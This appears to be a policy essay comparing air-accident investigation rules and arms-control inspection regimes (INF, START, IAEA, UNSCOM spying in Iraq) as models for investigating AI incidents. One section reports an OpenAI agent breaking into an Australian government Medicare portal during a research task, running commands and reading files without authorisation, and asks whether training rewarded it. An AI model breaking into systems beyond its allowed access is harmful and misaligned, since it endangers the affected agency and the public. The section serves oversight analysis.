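Air accident investigators have a narrower task than attachés but much deeper access. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). The state where an aircraft crashes normally runs the investigation, and other states may take part depending on their connection with the flight.

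| Connection with the accident | Whom the state may send | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft | An accredited representative and advisers | All aspects of the investigation |
| Gave information, facilities or experts on request | An accredited representative and advisers | The host may limit it to the matters the state helped with |
| Had citizens killed or seriously injured | An expert | The scene, facts approved for release, news of progress and the final report |

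Accredited representatives may visit the scene, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and receive copies of all relevant documents. They may also attend the reading of the flight recorders, component tests and the meetings where investigators discuss causes. Their advisers can include the manufacturer's own engineers, so Boeing staff may sit in on a foreign government's inquiry. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) typically sends representatives or experts to 50–100 overseas investigations a year (AAIB, 2025).

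In return, representatives must give the host all the relevant information they have, and may not divulge the investigation's progress or findings without the host's consent. The rules also protect draft reports, recorder data and documents. But a note to the rule on disclosure lets representatives report to their own states to "facilitate appropriate safety actions". The rule therefore limits what they publish much more than what they tell their own governments.

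The host has other protections. Its lead investigator controls the visitors' work, and the inquiry must be separate from any proceedings over blame. Annex 13 gives a practical reason for keeping witness statements and cockpit recordings confidential: people may stop speaking openly to investigators if others can use the material for purposes unrelated to safety.

American law, reproduced in ICAO's *United States SIP practices*, puts a time limit on this confidentiality. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the United States, needs the host's permission to disclose records of its part in a foreign investigation until the host publishes its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first. It must then release them. The restriction also covers any agency that receives information from the NTSB, which implies that the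 information may be shared within the government.

### The crash of China Eastern flight MU5735

On 21 March 2022 a Boeing 737-800 operated by China Eastern dived into a hillside in southern China and killed all 132 people on board. The United States had a right to take part in the investigation because an American company had designed and built the aircraft. Visas and pandemic quarantine complicated the trip, but an NTSB group of seven investigators and advisers had arrived by 2 April, according to a publication of the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) quoted in Dawn.

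China sent the most important evidence, the two flight recorders, to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735* (2026), a critical commentary based on files the NTSB later released, describes a joint team of four NTSB engineers and six CAAC staff. They could read five of the six memory chips in the flight data recorder, and they rebuilt a damaged connector to get sound from the cockpit voice recorder. Regan's *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (2026) reports that the NTSB sent four audio recordings to the CAAC and says it kept no copy. Demaneuf, who also went through the files for *China Eastern Airlines Flight MU5735*, found it hard to understand why the NTSB would keep no copy after so much work to recover the audio. One possible reason is that this assured China that nobody could obtain the recordings through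 an American records request.

#### The press reports

In May 2022, eight weeks after the crash, The Wall Street Journal reported that someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into its dive. It cited people familiar with the investigation, including one who knew of American officials' preliminary assessment. Other outlets soon repeated the story, including Bloomberg in *China Eastern Airlines crash may have been intentional nosedive, black-box data shows* (Whitley, 2022).

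The CAAC told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the NTSB staff on the investigation had confirmed releasing nothing (*US investigators tell CAAC they did not release China Eastern MU5735 crash*, 2022). Even if that is true, the Journal's report could have come from other American officials. The technical advisers came from Boeing, the engine maker and the Federal Aviation Administration, and other officials may have seen the assessment. Nobody has publicly identified the source. If an accredited representative or adviser supplied the information without China's consent, that person broke Annex 13.

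The recorder data, which became public four years later, support the main point of the leak. Both fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" while the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet. A pilot has to lift each switch before moving it, so an accidental knock is unlikely to have moved them. Experts quoted by the Associated Press agreed that someone had then sent the aircraft into a nosedive and a full roll. One of them, former NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti, thought the back-and-forth movement of the control wheel looked like a struggle, though he called the evidence inconclusive. The data do not show who moved the switches or why. The cockpit audio might show this, but only the CAAC has it.

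#### China's silence and the American release

The CAAC published a preliminary report in April 2022 and short statements on the first two anniversaries, none of which explained the dive. It published nothing in 2025 or 2026, although Annex 13 requires a public statement on every anniversary until the final report. A letter attributed to the CAAC circulated on Chinese social media in May 2025, refusing disclosure because it might endanger national security and social stability. Journalists had been unable to confirm that the letter was genuine when the American data appeared a year later.

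As the second anniversary approached, an NTSB official reminded the CAAC that the United States had formally notified ICAO that its practice differed from two of the Annex 13 rules on disclosure. *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an unofficial copy of the emails, shows that a CAAC official replied by asking for a virtual meeting, though the NTSB blacked out most of his reply. The two-year limit passed, but the data became public only after a Chinese citizen requested them in January 2026 under the US Freedom of Information Act. On 29 April the NTSB released 1,959 of the 2,818 pages it had found.

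The NTSB said its work had found no safety issues. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson declined to answer a question about the findings, and the CAAC did not respond to Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off*.

The arrangement gave China the use of an expert laboratory and let the United States check whether a widely used American aircraft had a fault. But China lost control of an embarrassing finding, partly through the press reports and later through an American law that had been in force all along. The public record contains no sign that the Americans used their access to study Chinese technology or defences, and there was little of either to study, since the aircraft was American. Protecting secrets would be harder in an AI investigation, because the system under investigation might be the most valuable secret involved.

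The case also involves a conflict of interest, because the Chinese state owns the airline and the CAAC both regulates it and leads the inquiry. In March 2026 ICAO's governing council adopted guidance on such conflicts, prompted by recent accidents in which investigators suspected deliberate interference. A state with a conflict may hand the investigation to another state or a regional body, or invite ICAO or other states to observe. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* (2026) describes these as measures that states "may take", so a government that prefers silence can ignore them. The council also clarified that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence. The amendment applies from 23 November 2028.

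### An AI agent on an Australian government portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

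The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office learned of the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know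 why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

#### Who would be entitled to attend

Australia investigated using its own systems' records and what OpenAI chose to provide. OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but there is no equivalent of Annex 13 for AI that would have entitled Australian investigators to examine the agent.

If Annex 13 applied to AI, the country leading the investigation would depend on where the incident "occurred". If it occurred at the server the agent entered, Australia would lead, and the United States could send an accredited representative, with OpenAI staff as advisers, because an American company had built and operated the agent. Australia could ask the US government for relevant information. But the American representative and advisers would also gain access to the relevant records of an Australian government network, including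 evidence of what its defenders had failed to notice.

Suppose instead that the incident occurred where the agent was running, in the United States. The American government would lead the investigation, even though the company under investigation was American. Australia, as the injured state, might get only the limited rights of a country whose citizens died in a crash. It could appoint a full representative if it supplied its server logs on request, but the Americans could limit the representative's role to matters connected with the logs.

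Neither version suits AI incidents well. After a plane crash, the country leading the inquiry usually has the wreckage and recorders. After an AI incident, the damaged country may have only its own server logs, while the developer holds most of the evidence about the agent. A workable rule would probably have to give that country a full representative at the developer, wherever the agent was running.

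#### What the representative would need to see

| Evidence | What it would help to establish | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The portal's server and network logs | What the agent requested and which files it received | Weak points in government systems |
| The agent's prompts, actions and written reasoning | What OpenAI asked for, and how the agent responded when the portal refused | How OpenAI designs tasks for its models |
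| Network permissions and monitoring alerts | Which limits OpenAI had set and why nobody stopped the run | Safeguards that an attacker could try to avoid |
| Training and scoring records for the run | Whether OpenAI's process rewarded an answer obtained by breaking in | Training methods |
| The same version of the model | Whether it would do the same again | Abilities of an unreleased model |
| Records of the later search through old runs | Whether the agent entered other sites, and why discovery took weeks | The names of other organisations affected |

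The agent's own record matters most because server logs cannot show what OpenAI had asked it to do. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* refers to both a training exercise and an evaluation. If the agent was being trained, investigators would need to know whether the break-in earned a reward, since that could have made the model more likely to break in again. BOL News also reports that the agent's access to three other government sites was authorised and limited to public information, whereas Information Age describes a failed attempt to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The full logs could show whether these accounts conflict.

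A representative could learn a good deal without taking the model away. Annex 13 entitles representatives to attend tests and simulations, and OpenAI staff could run the model against a copy of the portal while Australian investigators watched. One run would prove little because a model can respond differently to the same task. If the model broke in on one run in a thousand, investigators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a break-in. They would also have to trust that OpenAI was running the version from June.

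Logs pose a similar problem because the developer can edit them. Australia could compare the agent's record, request by request, with the logs from its own servers. OpenAI could also hand over a cryptographic hash of its logs when it first reported the breach. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators could use it to detect later edits, but not omissions made before the first report.

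Choosing the representative might be harder than listing the evidence. Air crash investigators usually come from a specialised civilian authority, but the forensic investigation of the Medicare breach was supported by the Australian Signals Directorate, which both collects foreign signals intelligence and defends government networks. The United States might let the agency's staff visit OpenAI because Australia is a close ally. It would have good reason to refuse the equivalent Chinese agency after a similar breach in China, since people who can reconstruct a break-in can also learn how to carry one out. A civilian investigation authority with its own technical staff would reduce this problem, but few governments could build one quickly.

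Godek and Elmgren wrote *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* for a planned meeting between the two governments. They propose a looser arrangement, modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. The two governments would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and hold consultations and reviews afterwards. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part.

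None of the four functions gives one state a right to attend the other's investigation or examine its evidence, so the proposal would not create accredited representatives. A notification procedure would still have helped in the Medicare case, where the first warning went to an inbox for tips from the public. But if either government suspected that the other was withholding logs, it could only ask for them.

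## What routine treaty inspections checked and what else they revealed

In 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. They carried out more than 150 over eight weeks in July and August 1988, according to the official American history in *Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* (2019). Both governments still worried about spying, but by then they had worked out in detail where inspectors could stand, what they could measure and who would take photographs.

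### From 1963 to 1988

Seismometers in 1963 could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so American inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors to verify a complete test ban. Soviet negotiators said that compulsory visits would amount to espionage. According to a top-secret American paper from that year, quoted in an online appendix by Coe and Vaynman, the main Soviet concern was that inspectors might find targets for an attack on Soviet forces. Soviet leaders also disliked having any authority on their territory that they did not control.

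Fear of espionage explains why the Soviets offered so few inspections better than it explains why the talks failed. Four more visits a year to earthquake sites would probably have revealed little beyond what the three the Soviets offered would have, and Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty wording.

American officials had similar fears but seldom had to admit them. In 1964 the United States publicly proposed a freeze on missile numbers with extensive inspections, but its officials privately decided that inspections of missile plants were not in the American interest, partly because inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that help them get past missile defences. Coe and Vaynman document that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted, confident that Moscow would refuse.

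In the 1980s the Soviet Union stopped refusing on-site inspections. During the talks on the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Officials in Washington then realised that this would let Soviet inspectors demand to see any American factory. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections. The Soviet chief of the general staff warned the Politburo in 1986 that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, but the political leaders overruled him. Soviet agencies had concluded that earlier fears of inspection were exaggerated.

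The final treaty allowed visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring outside one factory on each side.

### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The American monitors went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Its missile plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was inside the canister, where the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

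Inspectors could not enter the plant, so they had to find that 20-centimetre difference at the gate. The treaty's inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, set out the procedure.

1. Soviet officials declared every shipment large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage, and said whether it contained a missile or stage of at least that size.
2. The Americans could measure and weigh any vehicle leaving the plant. If it was too small or too light, they could look no further.
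3. They could X-ray a declared missile inside its closed canister. The machine, called CargoScan, measured the second stage.
4. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look at the missile inside.

The most useful collateral information came from the official paperwork. Each month the team leader had to report how many vehicles had left carrying missiles or stages of SS-20 size or larger. This gave the Americans a running count of new SS-25s, which the treaty did not limit.

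The X-ray machine caused the worst dispute. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to its operating procedures, its radiation safety rules and the storage of its magnetic tapes. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a missile, which then stayed in its railcar under American observation for eight days. On 9 March they announced that they were moving it out, though they opened the canister when the American commander asked. Two more missiles left that day without a scan. Experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and scanning began by the end of the month. Soviet officials later complained that the images showed several centimetres more of the missile than the treaty allowed the Americans to examine.

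Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, had a simpler job. They watched a plant that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile and measured large cargoes with a tape and a fixed rod. The Soviet Union chose not to install an X-ray machine. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and the inspectors could watch every departure, so they could also learn the pattern of work at a plant that still did other work.

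Andersson Sundén and colleagues are broadly right that thirty Americans watched the Votkinsk plant for thirteen years, but some details of their account differ from the treaty record. The missiles left by rail, not by truck, although the Americans monitored road traffic too. Thirty was the maximum number of inspectors, and up to 23 of them were contractors, including engineers, medical staff and cooks. The Soviet inspectors in Utah did not do quite "the same", because they did not have to distinguish a permitted missile from a similar banned one.

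INF monitoring ended at both sites on 31 May 2001, just short of thirteen years after it began. The Americans had also been monitoring the Votkinsk plant under START since January 1995, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They stayed there until START expired in December 2009. START limited intercontinental missiles, so counting SS-25s, which had provided collateral information under the INF Treaty, became part of the inspectors' job.

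### What the precautions could and could not stop

Each government gave the other lists of up to 200 proposed inspectors, and the host could reject names. When inspectors arrived, escorts examined their equipment and impounded anything the treaty did not require. Inspectors could take approved measuring devices to the site. Equipment they stored at the entry point stayed in tamper-proof containers, in a secure facility that neither side could enter alone. On ordinary site visits, only an escort took photographs, at the inspectors' request, with a camera that produced two instant prints, one for each side.

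The rules also barred inspectors on a site visit from looking inside any room or container too small to hold a banned item, such as a locked filing cabinet.

Short notice helped the inspectors by giving the host less time to move a banned missile. A team gave at least 16 hours' warning of its arrival in the country but did not name the site until it had landed. The host then had nine hours to get the team there, which was also enough time to cover or lock away unrelated equipment. Some hosts were too protective. After rehearsals at American bases, Roland Lajoie, the head of the US inspection agency, complained that there were "too many people in the security role, too close" (Los Angeles Times, *The Moscow Summit*).

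Permanent monitors were harder to isolate because they lived in the host country. At Votkinsk they shared a compound of about 2.5 acres. The treaty let them travel up to 50 kilometres for leisure, with permission and usually with an escort. Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse from 1991, wrote that they had to ask 24 hours ahead and that the Russians refused about as often as they agreed. Even so, she attended an Orthodox Easter service, dined with officials at a country house, and studied the Russian medical system closely enough to write assessments of it. In Utah, Soviet inspectors spoke at churches and service clubs and attended sports events, always with escorts, but they could not visit private homes.

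In a 1951 estimate on arms inspections, the CIA expected each side to pick up "collateral" information about the other's economy, training and equipment maintenance. It thought the United States would gain more, because Soviet society was more closed.

Two rules in the protocol favoured the inspectors. Their papers had the same protection as a diplomat's, so escorts could not read their notes. Inspectors also could not disclose what they had learned without permission from their own governments, which could prevent leaks to newspapers but did not stop them from telling an intelligence service at home.

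### Intelligence officers on the teams

Vaynman writes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that American and Soviet inspection teams "routinely had an intelligence component" and that both sides quietly accepted it. She gives no source for this, but other evidence makes the claim credible. According to FAS, the first two American commanders at Votkinsk, Douglas Englund and George Connell, had both been military attachés in Moscow. Scott Ritter, a lieutenant in the first team, was a Marine intelligence officer who later became a weapons inspector in Iraq.

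The Los Angeles Times (1988), citing unnamed sources, reported that eight people with intelligence backgrounds had been cut from the Soviet lists. Seven of them were meant to live at Magna, outside an American rocket plant. A permanent post there evidently caused more concern than a one-day visit.

Both governments needed inspectors who spoke the other's language and could recognise its missiles, and many people with those skills worked in intelligence. An intelligence background therefore does not prove that an inspector came to spy. Inspectors with that background could do an honest inspection and then tell former colleagues what they had noticed. There is better evidence that this happened than that it was valuable, because nobody has published a full account of what either side gained from it.

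### Counting warheads under covers

The START treaty signed in 1991 relied mainly on declarations. Each side listed its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases, and inspectors checked samples of the list. Brigadier General Gregory Govan, who then headed the US inspection agency, called the exchange of information "the heart" of START. Congress had expected inspections to be much more extensive. The *National Defense Authorization Act* of 1989 cites an estimate that inspectors might need access to about 2,500 places in the Soviet Union, compared with 120 under the INF Treaty.

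After the first round of visits, each side could make up to 15 inspections a year to check updated data and another ten to count warheads. According to the treaty analysis published by FAS, inspectors could confirm the number and type of declared items at a site and that no others were present. The two sides also exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight.

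New START, which replaced the treaty in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were at places such as storage and repair sites. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host covered each warhead and opened the missile's nose. The inspectors could count the covered objects but not see the warheads' design. If the host said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. They had no right to inspect warheads in storage.

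In 2005 the US State Department complained that some Russian covers hid so much that it was hard for inspectors to be sure that a missile carried no extra warheads.

A small inspection quota can still deter large violations. If a state secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and inspectors picked ten missiles at random in a year, they would have a 65% chance of choosing at least one altered missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the state altered only 2%, the chance would be 18%.

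New START did not include portal monitoring. In 2001, Russia had lost its right to monitor a missile plant in Utah after the United States stopped making the missile being monitored there, and it resented being the only side with foreign inspectors at its factory gates. The new treaty only required Russia to announce when missiles left its plant at Votkinsk.

The two sides completed 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors, complaining that Western travel restrictions kept its own teams out of the United States. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Ukrainian drones had recently attacked Russian bomber bases. Putin said that Western specialists had helped and called it absurd that the West now wanted to inspect those bases, an objection similar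 to the Soviet worry about targets in 1963.

Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits, and American satellites could still count silos and submarines, but the warheads inside missiles were harder to count. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, a question inspectors could have helped answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

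### Photographs that every member could buy

Members of the Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, opened their whole territory to flights by other members' unarmed aircraft, at 72 hours' notice and within annual quotas. They did not declare anything for inspectors to check. The Soviet Union had rejected a similar American proposal in 1955 as a cover for spying.

The host inspected the aircraft and its cameras beforehand, sent its own staff on the flight and could insist on supplying the aircraft. The cameras could show objects as small as 30 centimetres across, which was enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The best spy satellites could record more detail. Other treaty members could buy copies of the pictures.

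Almost everything under the route was collateral information, but the host knew exactly what the visitor had recorded. A host never has such demonstrable control over an inspector's memory. However, the host could not control who else saw the pictures. When the United States left in 2020, Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images to Washington. Their response did not satisfy Russia, which left in December 2021.

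### Who inspects, in 33 treaties

Members of the Open Skies Treaty inspected each other directly, which is the most common arrangement in arms control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

| Feature | Finding |
|---|---|
| Inspectors under two-party treaties | The parties themselves in 95% of cases; an international body in 4.9% |
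| Inspectors under treaties with many members | An international body in 47.4% of cases |
| Remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors | 8–9 times as common with international bodies as with party-on-party inspectors |
| Promises not to interfere with national technical means | Ten, all in two-party treaties |
| Bans on hiding things from national technical means | Seven, all in two-party treaties |

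The INF Treaty went beyond the promises in the last two rows. It let the United States ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of SS-25 garages so that the insides were visible to satellites.

These two rows also show how much depends on what a database includes and how it classifies its entries. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had more than twenty members, and its Article XV banned concealment and interference with national technical means. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty also forbids such interference. Both are precedents for protecting this kind of monitoring in a treaty with many members, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that an AI treaty that did so would be novel.

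The percentages also need care because they come from only 99 mechanisms. The 4.9% of two-party mechanisms that used international bodies amounts to four at most, so the tenfold difference in such use is based on very few cases. The mechanisms are not fully independent, since several often come from one treaty and later treaties copied earlier ones.

Counts of treaty clauses also cannot show whether anyone used them. The test ban treaty, for example, provides for on-site inspections but has never entered into force. The sample omits failed negotiations because they left no clauses to count, and those are the cases in which fear of espionage was strongest. Even where inspections took place, counting who carried them out does not show what the inspectors learned.

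### Nuclear material and chemical plants

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Inspectors weigh the declared nuclear material, take samples, and fit seals and cameras that keep working after they leave. They check whether enough material to make a bomb is missing, an amount the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. A camera on a storage pond replaces many visits but records much less of the site than an inspector would see.

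Plants that enrich uranium are harder to inspect, because a visitor who studied the centrifuges could help another country build them. In the early 1980s, states that owned such plants agreed to a compromise with the IAEA under which inspectors measure material mostly outside the centrifuge halls. They can ask to enter the halls a limited number of times a year, and the operator must let them in within about two hours. The operator then has time to cover sensitive parts, but not to rebuild the pipework after making bomb-grade uranium.

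OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that states declared, finishing in 2023. They also visit ordinary chemical plants that could make weapons, where recipes and customers are trade secrets. When they analyse a sample, they can set the instrument to report only chemicals on an agreed list, so that it does not identify the company's other products. But they still see the plant, and most can work at the OPCW for no more than seven years.

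The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections anywhere, with steps to protect unrelated secrets. In 1984, while the United States was drafting its proposal for the treaty, the Defense Department favoured unimpeded access to all government sites. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that a rival could then enter a secret American site by lodging a complaint. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the protections would work against a hostile team.

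Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems: the INF Treaty, START, New START and the IAEA's stricter rules since the 1990s. But there were only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and a successful secret violation would not appear in the record. The IAEA's earlier system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, most seriously in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb.

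### When intelligence agencies help inspectors

After Iraq, the IAEA relied more on tips from national intelligence agencies. An inspectorate has no spies or spy satellites, and it cannot search a whole country.

In 1992 the IAEA's own samples suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency showed the photographs to its governing board and demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused, accused the IAEA of acting on American intelligence, and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs were useful to the inspectors, but they also gave North Korea a reason to call them partisan.

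Inspectors have to judge whether a tip is genuine. In 2011 the IAEA said that more than ten member states had given it information about suspected weapons work in Iran. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it had not seen the originals, which the suppliers often withheld to protect their sources. Vaynman points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that commercial satellite pictures can ease this problem because inspectors can show them to everyone.

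The IAEA does not officially give out inspection information in return for tips, but an intelligence agency that supplies a tip can still learn from the response. If it names a building and inspectors soon ask to enter, the host's reaction and the inspectors' report help the agency judge its source. The host also learns from the request that someone has been watching the building.

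## When inspections were used for spying

In Iraq in the 1990s, national intelligence agencies gave weapons inspectors tips, much of their equipment and some of their staff. The United States used the equipment and staff to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. More evidence supports this accusation of spying than any other made against an international inspectorate.

### Why UNSCOM needed intelligence agencies

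After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council assigned verification of nuclear disarmament to the IAEA and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify the rest. According to the Arms Control Association, the plan was that Iraq would declare its weapons, the inspectors would check the declarations, and the Council would then decide whether to lift economic sanctions. Because the Council acted under Chapter 7 of the UN Charter, it could use force if Iraq did not comply.

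This procedure depended on honest declarations, but Iraq declared only what it thought the inspectors already knew. In 1991 it secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with the records that could have proved the destruction. UNSCOM had to search for what was missing, but according to TIME, which interviewed intelligence and military officials in January 1999, it never had its own intelligence section. In 1992 UNSCOM asked UN members for help. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane with its crew and supplied satellite photographs. Richard Butler, who later became UNSCOM's chairman, said that 40 or more other countries contributed. Many lent experts to the inspection teams, and Russia sent a senior KGB officer who had served in New York.

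In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and explained how Iraq hid its weapons work. The Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization ran the concealment, and they also guarded Saddam. Anyone who followed their movements to find hidden documents would also learn how to find him.

### How the United States took over the listening

UNSCOM decided to intercept the guards' communications. Scott Ritter, by then a leading inspector, obtained scanners from Israel that picked up radio and mobile phone traffic, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. TIME reported that British analysts worked through thousands of hours of recordings, 99% of which were useless. By the end of 1997 Butler feared that the Iraqis would search an inspector and find the equipment.

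The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, offered an automatic listening system. In March 1998 American military intelligence officers entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and hid listening devices in ordinary objects. The devices sent recordings by satellite to NSA headquarters in Maryland, where computers searched them for key words.

This removed the danger to inspectors, but it also gave the NSA control of the raw recordings, so UNSCOM could not tell what was being withheld. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the parts relevant to disarmament and kept other material.

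That month, inspectors first entered Saddam's presidential sites under an agreement that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had negotiated in February. Diplomats went with them, partly to reassure Iraq about the purpose of the visits.

A second operation began in 1996, according to a Washington Post report of March 1999. UNSCOM was setting up a system to send pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. The American technicians who installed and ran it hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike with the scanners, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and the messages had nothing to do with its work. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, also citing the Post, adds that at least two other technicians on the camera system were CIA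 employees.

### What each side admitted

On 6 January 1999, three weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that information obtained through UNSCOM had been used to help choose targets. They cited sources in Annan's office.

RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes Butler's reply, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" He said UNSCOM had used outside help only for disarmament, but the governments that helped it could still have had other purposes. Annan said publicly that there was no evidence, only rumours. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* reported that his confidants had told the Post he was convinced Washington had used the eavesdropping to penetrate Saddam's security apparatus.

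American officials soon conceded that American spies had worked undercover on UN teams, according to a 7 January New York Times report quoted in Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness*. Other officials told TIME that the devices had recorded information about Saddam's guards and possible bombing targets, but that the information had helped "only moderately". A senior intelligence officer asked whether they were supposed to put their fingers in their ears when they heard something interesting. Administration officials blamed Iraq for using the same organisations both to hide weapons and to protect the regime.

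Ritter, who had resigned in 1998 and accused the Clinton administration of undermining inspections, went further in a book due out in April 1999. He wrote that he and a senior CIA official had organised some of the most complicated inspections together, and that the CIA had put paramilitary officers on the teams. He also wrote that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with one team during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised the coup attempt. The White House denied that it had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to help overthrow Saddam.

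| Claim | Main source | What the US government said |
|---|---|---|
| The United States supplied photographs and interception equipment at UNSCOM's request | US government | Confirmed |
| It kept recordings that UNSCOM did not receive | Administration officials | Conceded, as a by-product of helping UNSCOM |
| The recordings helped it choose targets in December 1998 | Sources in Annan's office | Unnamed officials conceded some use |
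| Technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's cameras without its knowledge | Unnamed US officials and documents, in The Washington Post | Declined to comment directly |
| CIA officers used an inspection to support a coup | Ritter | Denied |

Ritter was well placed to know who was on the teams but less likely to know what CIA officers had arranged with Iraqi plotters. The New York Times noted that he did not provide proof of all his claims. The claim about hidden antennas is better supported, since the Post drew on officials and documents. If its report is accurate, the antennas were also the clearest abuse, because they did nothing for disarmament.

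### What followed

The disclosures made it harder for UNSCOM to return to Iraq, though the inspections had already ended. Iraq had banned them in August 1998 and stopped the remaining monitoring in October, and the staff left just before the December bombing. Russia and China already wanted Butler replaced, and France wanted inspectors who were not on loan from governments. On 4 February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term.

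A UN panel reviewed the system in March. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so its support for continued inspections was unsurprising. The panel proposed monitoring that would be, if anything, more intrusive, but it wanted the inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff worked for the UN. Its first chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in exchange.

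Iraq let inspectors back only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In their absence, American intelligence agencies had lost their best view of Iraq's weapons sites. Coe and Vaynman note that when the agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption.

### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors

Iraq had no such weapons in 2003. Coe and Vaynman say it had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. They argue that it still obstructed inspectors because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and could use what the inspectors learned. Inspectors had reason to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a visitor could also learn how to get past his guards.

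Their best evidence is that almost every visit Iraq blocked involved palaces, the Special Security Organization or similar sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had also intercepted the inspectors' telephone calls and faxes, and by early 1998 it knew of their cooperation with Israel.

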